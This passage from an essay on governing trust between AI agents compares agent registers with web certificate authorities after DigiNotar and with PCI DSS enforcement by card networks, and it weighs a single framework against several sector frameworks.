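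When the researchers removed the suspicious reviews, 86.8% of rated agents on Base had no valid feedback left, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum. The system was less than four months old, and its register for independent checks, meant to support riskier transactions, had not launched on any of the three blockchains. The results show that a public register attracts fake entries when nobody controls admission and joining costs almost nothing. They do not show that every decentralised system must fail, and Xiong and colleagues propose fixes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) concludes that blockchains can make particular claims easy to audit, such as whether a payment took place, but cannot make trust unnecessary.

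### Two trust systems that did form

A web certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and each browser has a list of authorities it accepts. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority with about 50 employees, and issued false certificates, including one for Google. Someone holding that certificate could pose as Google and read people's email.

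Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, permanently removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted authorities. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives the reasons. DigiNotar had discovered some of the false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla. It eventually confirmed more than 200, but its logs were incomplete, so no one could know how many existed. Attackers were also already using the false certificates. CISA's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011) records that Microsoft removed DigiNotar from its own list and that Google and Apple issued security updates. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks.

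The browser makers' power had limits. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for government websites, and it withdrew the exemption only after a government audit. Mozilla also did not remove Comodo, another authority, which had immediately reported a similar incident. One reader objected that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner". Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in its products and that users could choose another browser.

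The card industry's equivalent is PCI DSS, a security standard for companies that handle card data. Visa and other card companies created the council that publishes it, according to ITPro's *Visa says RBS Worldpay and Heartland not PCI compliant*. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) states that it imposes no consequences for non-compliance and leaves fines to the card brands. Mastercard's *SPME Manual* requires every bank, shop and service provider that handles card data to comply, and larger shops and all service providers must also demonstrate their compliance.

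The networks have used this power unevenly. In 2005 Visa announced that it would stop accepting transactions from CardSystems, a payment processor, after a breach that exposed more than 40 million card accounts. CardSystems later sold its assets. Two larger processors disclosed breaches despite having passed their latest inspections, RBS WorldPay in December 2008 and Heartland in January 2009. According to Digital Transactions' *Visa Acts Against Heartland, RBS*, Visa took both off its list of compliant processors, put Heartland on probation and announced fines for Heartland's banks, but let the company keep processing cards. A ban would have disrupted payments for many shops.

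Visa blamed Heartland's breach on a "lack of ongoing vigilance" after the company's inspection, according to *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* (2009). That may be true, but if every breach is the company's fault, no breach can count as evidence against the standard. PCI DSS is stronger evidence that penalties can make companies adopt a security standard than that adopting one keeps attackers out.

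The two systems have several conditions in common, and agents meet only some of them.

| Condition | Web certificates | PCI DSS | Agents in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow claim that someone can check | This key belongs to this website | This company applies the listed safeguards | Yes for identity and spending limits; no for behaviour |
| A gatekeeper that members cannot do without | Browser makers | Card networks | Yes in card payments and large marketplaces; mostly no elsewhere |
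| A sanction that hurts | Removal from the browser | Fines, probation or exclusion | Only where such a gatekeeper exists |
| A reason for the gatekeeper to act | Its own users are at risk | Fraud costs its members money | Strong for card networks; weak for protocol foundations |
| A way to notice failures | False certificates appear in use | Stolen card data leads to fraud | Weak, because a manipulated agent's signatures are valid |

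Settled liability is not on the list because web certificates worked without much of it. Expelling DigiNotar ended its business but did not compensate the people whose email the attackers could read. Visa, by contrast, had a programme that recovered part of the card banks' costs from the processor that was breached. A framework that only establishes who runs an agent could therefore form before anyone settles who pays for the agent's mistakes. The shop would still want to know who would pay for them before it sent money to a new account.

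In both systems, a few companies controlled access to something very many users wanted, and they enforced rules on everyone's behalf without needing a treaty or a global regulator. The companies that host small shops' websites or process their payments could perhaps do the same with agents. A few large ones serve a great many shops and could refuse unregistered assistants for all of them at once.

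### Too early, already solved, or in need of new foundations

It may be too early for a common framework. Anthropic released MCP only in November 2024, while the card networks had operated for decades before they agreed on PCI DSS in 2004. Some consolidation has already happened, since MCP and A2A now share a foundation, and Google and Mastercard have given their payment designs to FIDO. The lack of time is a good explanation for the competing drafts and NIST's unfinished overlays, but a poor one for the missing gatekeeper, because waiting does not give anyone the power to expel an agent. Browser makers could act against DigiNotar in days because they already controlled the list of certificate authorities their browsers trusted.

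Others think the existing standards are enough once companies apply them. Riley argues that the basic arrangement is an old one, in which somebody ships a program, the program asks for personal data, and the user authorises the source to share it. Tome finds the outline of a "Know Your Agent" standard in NIST's February concept paper, including verifiable identities, minimal access and audit trails. The breaches at Drift and LiteLLM support this view, since ordinary controls protected some users of the same products. The view is probably right about most of the work inside one company, but between parties that don't know each other, the existing standards cover only the technical part. Riley acknowledges this by asking for new institutions.

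Those who call for new foundations point out that older systems relied on people being slow. The American Arbitration Association argues that the tedious steps of showing identification and clicking through terms were themselves a source of trust. It cites ETH Zurich researchers whose AI models solved every one of Google's reCAPTCHA tests, which are meant to distinguish people from programs. *InterSAGE* and similar proposals would build trust into the protocols agents use. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) objects to solutions that depend on a central provider, because strangers have no provider they both trust.

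The gap behind that objection is real, but ERC-8004 shows how hard it is to fill without a gatekeeper. The new proposals also rely heavily on familiar parts, such as signatures, credentials and tamper-evident records. These can improve the evidence about what an agent did, but they can't be used to predict what it will do when a stranger's text misleads it. If agents need a new foundation, they need it for behaviour, and a better protocol may not provide it. The old standards look adequate for identity and simple limits on authority, but there is nobody to enforce them.

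### One framework or several

Tome calls for a single framework that works across every field. This would appeal to a small shop, which can't learn a different set of rules for each assistant. It would also stop assistant makers from choosing the most lenient scheme.

The harm a mistake can cause varies widely between fields. Hu and Rong propose separate "trust zones" with controlled gateways between them. Agents in health care would need clinical credentials, human oversight and special record-keeping, while agents in gaming would need far fewer safeguards. A single set of rules would be either too strict for gaming or too weak to protect patients. Separate frameworks could also start sooner, because a card network or a hospital association already has members and a way to discipline them.

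Several frameworks could coexist without every pair of companies needing a separate agreement. If a hundred companies belonged to ten sector frameworks, and every framework made an agreement with every other, there would be 45 agreements between frameworks instead of 4,950 between companies.

A universal framework would also create a single point of failure. If one register approved every agent in the world, an intruder could use it to approve malicious agents for banks, shops and hospitals at once. A mistake could shut out millions of legitimate agents. An institution can also become too important to expel, as Heartland shows.

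Dividing the work among many bodies doesn't remove this danger by itself. In 2011, browsers generally accepted any authority on their list for any website, so DigiNotar, a small authority, could endanger Google's users even though Google had never been its customer. Suppose 50 authorities each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach is then about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Any such breach threatens everyone if every authority can vouch for everything. Limiting each authority to its own sector would keep most of the damage within that sector.

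The sectors could still share the parts that work the same way everywhere, such as the credential format and the cancellation method, while each kept its own rules on admission, evidence and losses. Requests that involve more than one sector would be the hard cases. The traveller who fell ill before the flight to Lisbon might ask the assistant to get a doctor's note from a hospital and send it to the airline for a refund. A travel credential should not give access to medical records, so the hospital would need the traveller's permission to release that one document. The two sectors would also have to agree beforehand on who pays if the assistant sends the whole medical file.
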